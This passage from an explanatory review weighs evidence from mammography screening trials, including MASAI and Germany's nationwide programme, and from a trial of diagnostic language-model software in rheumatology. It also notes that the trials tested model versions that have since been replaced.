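| Two radiologists and the model | 4.84 | 3.10% |

The model alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at finding cancer. With it as the only reader, the programme would have found about four fewer cancers and recalled about 770 fewer women. Of the mammography studies here, this one comes closest to testing in live care whether a model is more accurate than radiologists working normally. However, the conference helped decide who was recalled, so part of the low recall rate may be due to the radiologists. The cancer counts also include only cancers found at screening, so they leave out any that every reader missed.

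#### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara, the model from the Australian screening study, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the model's marks on the images if the score was 8 or higher.

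*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the model and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Ciurescu and colleagues report that in the full trial the detection rate was 1.29 times as high with the model (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and radiologists did 44% less screen reading.

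Finding more cancers does not by itself show that women benefit, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

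| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The model's group narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin, because the upper limit was just below 1.20. The trial did not show that the model reduced interval cancers. The model's group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but Gommers and colleagues present those differences only as descriptive.

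By these percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with the model (82 against 93), and the favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer. Without the model, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers that doctors can now treat earlier, and others may be harmless. Longer follow-up could help to tell them apart.

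The rise in sensitivity needs the same caution. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so each extra cancer it finds raises sensitivity, including a harmless one. Finding 338 cancers would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if interval cancers had not fallen.

#### The German programme

The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 463,094 women who had mammograms at 12 sites in Germany's national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to read it in a viewer with a model's help, so the study was not randomised. The model tagged clearly normal mammograms, and it warned a radiologist who was about to clear one that it had rated highly suspicious.

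| Per 1,000 women | With the model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The headline result is an adjusted gain of 17.6% in cancers found, with no more recalls. In the raw counts, the gain is 8% and the group with the model had clearly more recalls. Adjustment was necessary because radiologists tended to use the model's viewer for mammograms that the model rated normal, and some teams used it much more than others. In a check where the true effect should have been zero, Eisemann and colleagues found a difference of 0.8%, which supports their method. Still, more than half of the gain and the entire advantage in recalls depend on the adjustment being right.

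About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The study did not report interval cancers. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the model.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including the German one, and found a detection ratio of 1.22. Three randomised or paired prospective trials gave a ratio of 1.13, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.55. The reviewers note that confounding would produce this difference. However, the interval is too wide to show whether it did, and the randomised MASAI trial found a larger gain than the German study.

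#### What the screening studies tested

MASAI and the German study compared radiologists using a model with radiologists working without one. Their results are evidence about whether patients are better off when doctors use the model, although neither study measured deaths. They cannot show whether a model alone is more accurate than a radiologist. In the German study, 204 women in the group with the model were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted the model's warning, and radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms the model had tagged as normal. A model could add those 204 diagnoses and still be less accurate overall than the radiologists using it.

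Simulations on old scans appear to have underestimated the gain. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, mostly retrospective simulations in which a model replaced or directed some of the readers, and found a detection ratio of 1.01, compared with 1.29 in MASAI. Verification bias, which hides cancers that only the model flagged, may explain some of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the studies also used different models and different ways of combining them with radiologists.

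### Faster doctors, equally accurate

ALLIANCE, a randomised trial posted in August 2026, tested whether Prof. Valmed, language-model software cleared for medical use in Europe, helps physicians diagnose rheumatic disease. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries took part. They diagnosed each case, consulted either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources, and then diagnosed it again.

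| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before consulting anything | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software more than halved the time, but physicians who used it were no more accurate than those who looked things up (*p* = 0.98), though they rated the support more highly. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed, working alone, also named the correct disease in 33.3% of cases. It was better than physicians without references and about equal to physicians with them, so physicians using it were unlikely to do much better than the control group.

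The trial tested whether the software improves doctors' decisions, which is one step towards showing a benefit to patients. According to RheumNow, the physicians worked on written case scenarios, so the result is not direct evidence about patients in care. The cases were also hard and came from a single specialty. The time saved could matter in a busy clinic.

An earlier trial with a different outcome suggests that the user matters. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also spent longer on each case, 505 seconds compared with 287. Students have more to learn from a model than hospital physicians do, and perhaps these students spent the extra time questioning its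 answers.

Neither trial tested MAI-DxO or o1, the systems that outscored physicians on past cases by much wider margins. A more accurate model could improve physicians' decisions more, but physicians may not follow its advice. In the older vignette study whose scores Brodeur and colleagues reused, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. Microsoft's planned study in Boston would test MAI-DxO's accuracy, not whether it improves physicians' decisions.

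### Trials of versions already replaced

Trials are slow. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main outcome in January 2026, partly because interval cancers take two years to appear. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but by the time the results came out, version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 had a higher AUC (0.928 against 0.908) and gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It was no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 89 of 200 compared with 90 before, as 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. Among women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, the share with the top score rose from 25% to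 31%.

In a programme run like MASAI, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms given the top score. Version 2.1 would therefore send about 5% more mammograms to a second reader, and would select some different women. The trial's result probably roughly applies to the newer version, but nobody has measured interval cancers in women randomly assigned to screening with it. Repeating the trial for each update would take years, so hospitals will usually have to judge updates from old mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did.
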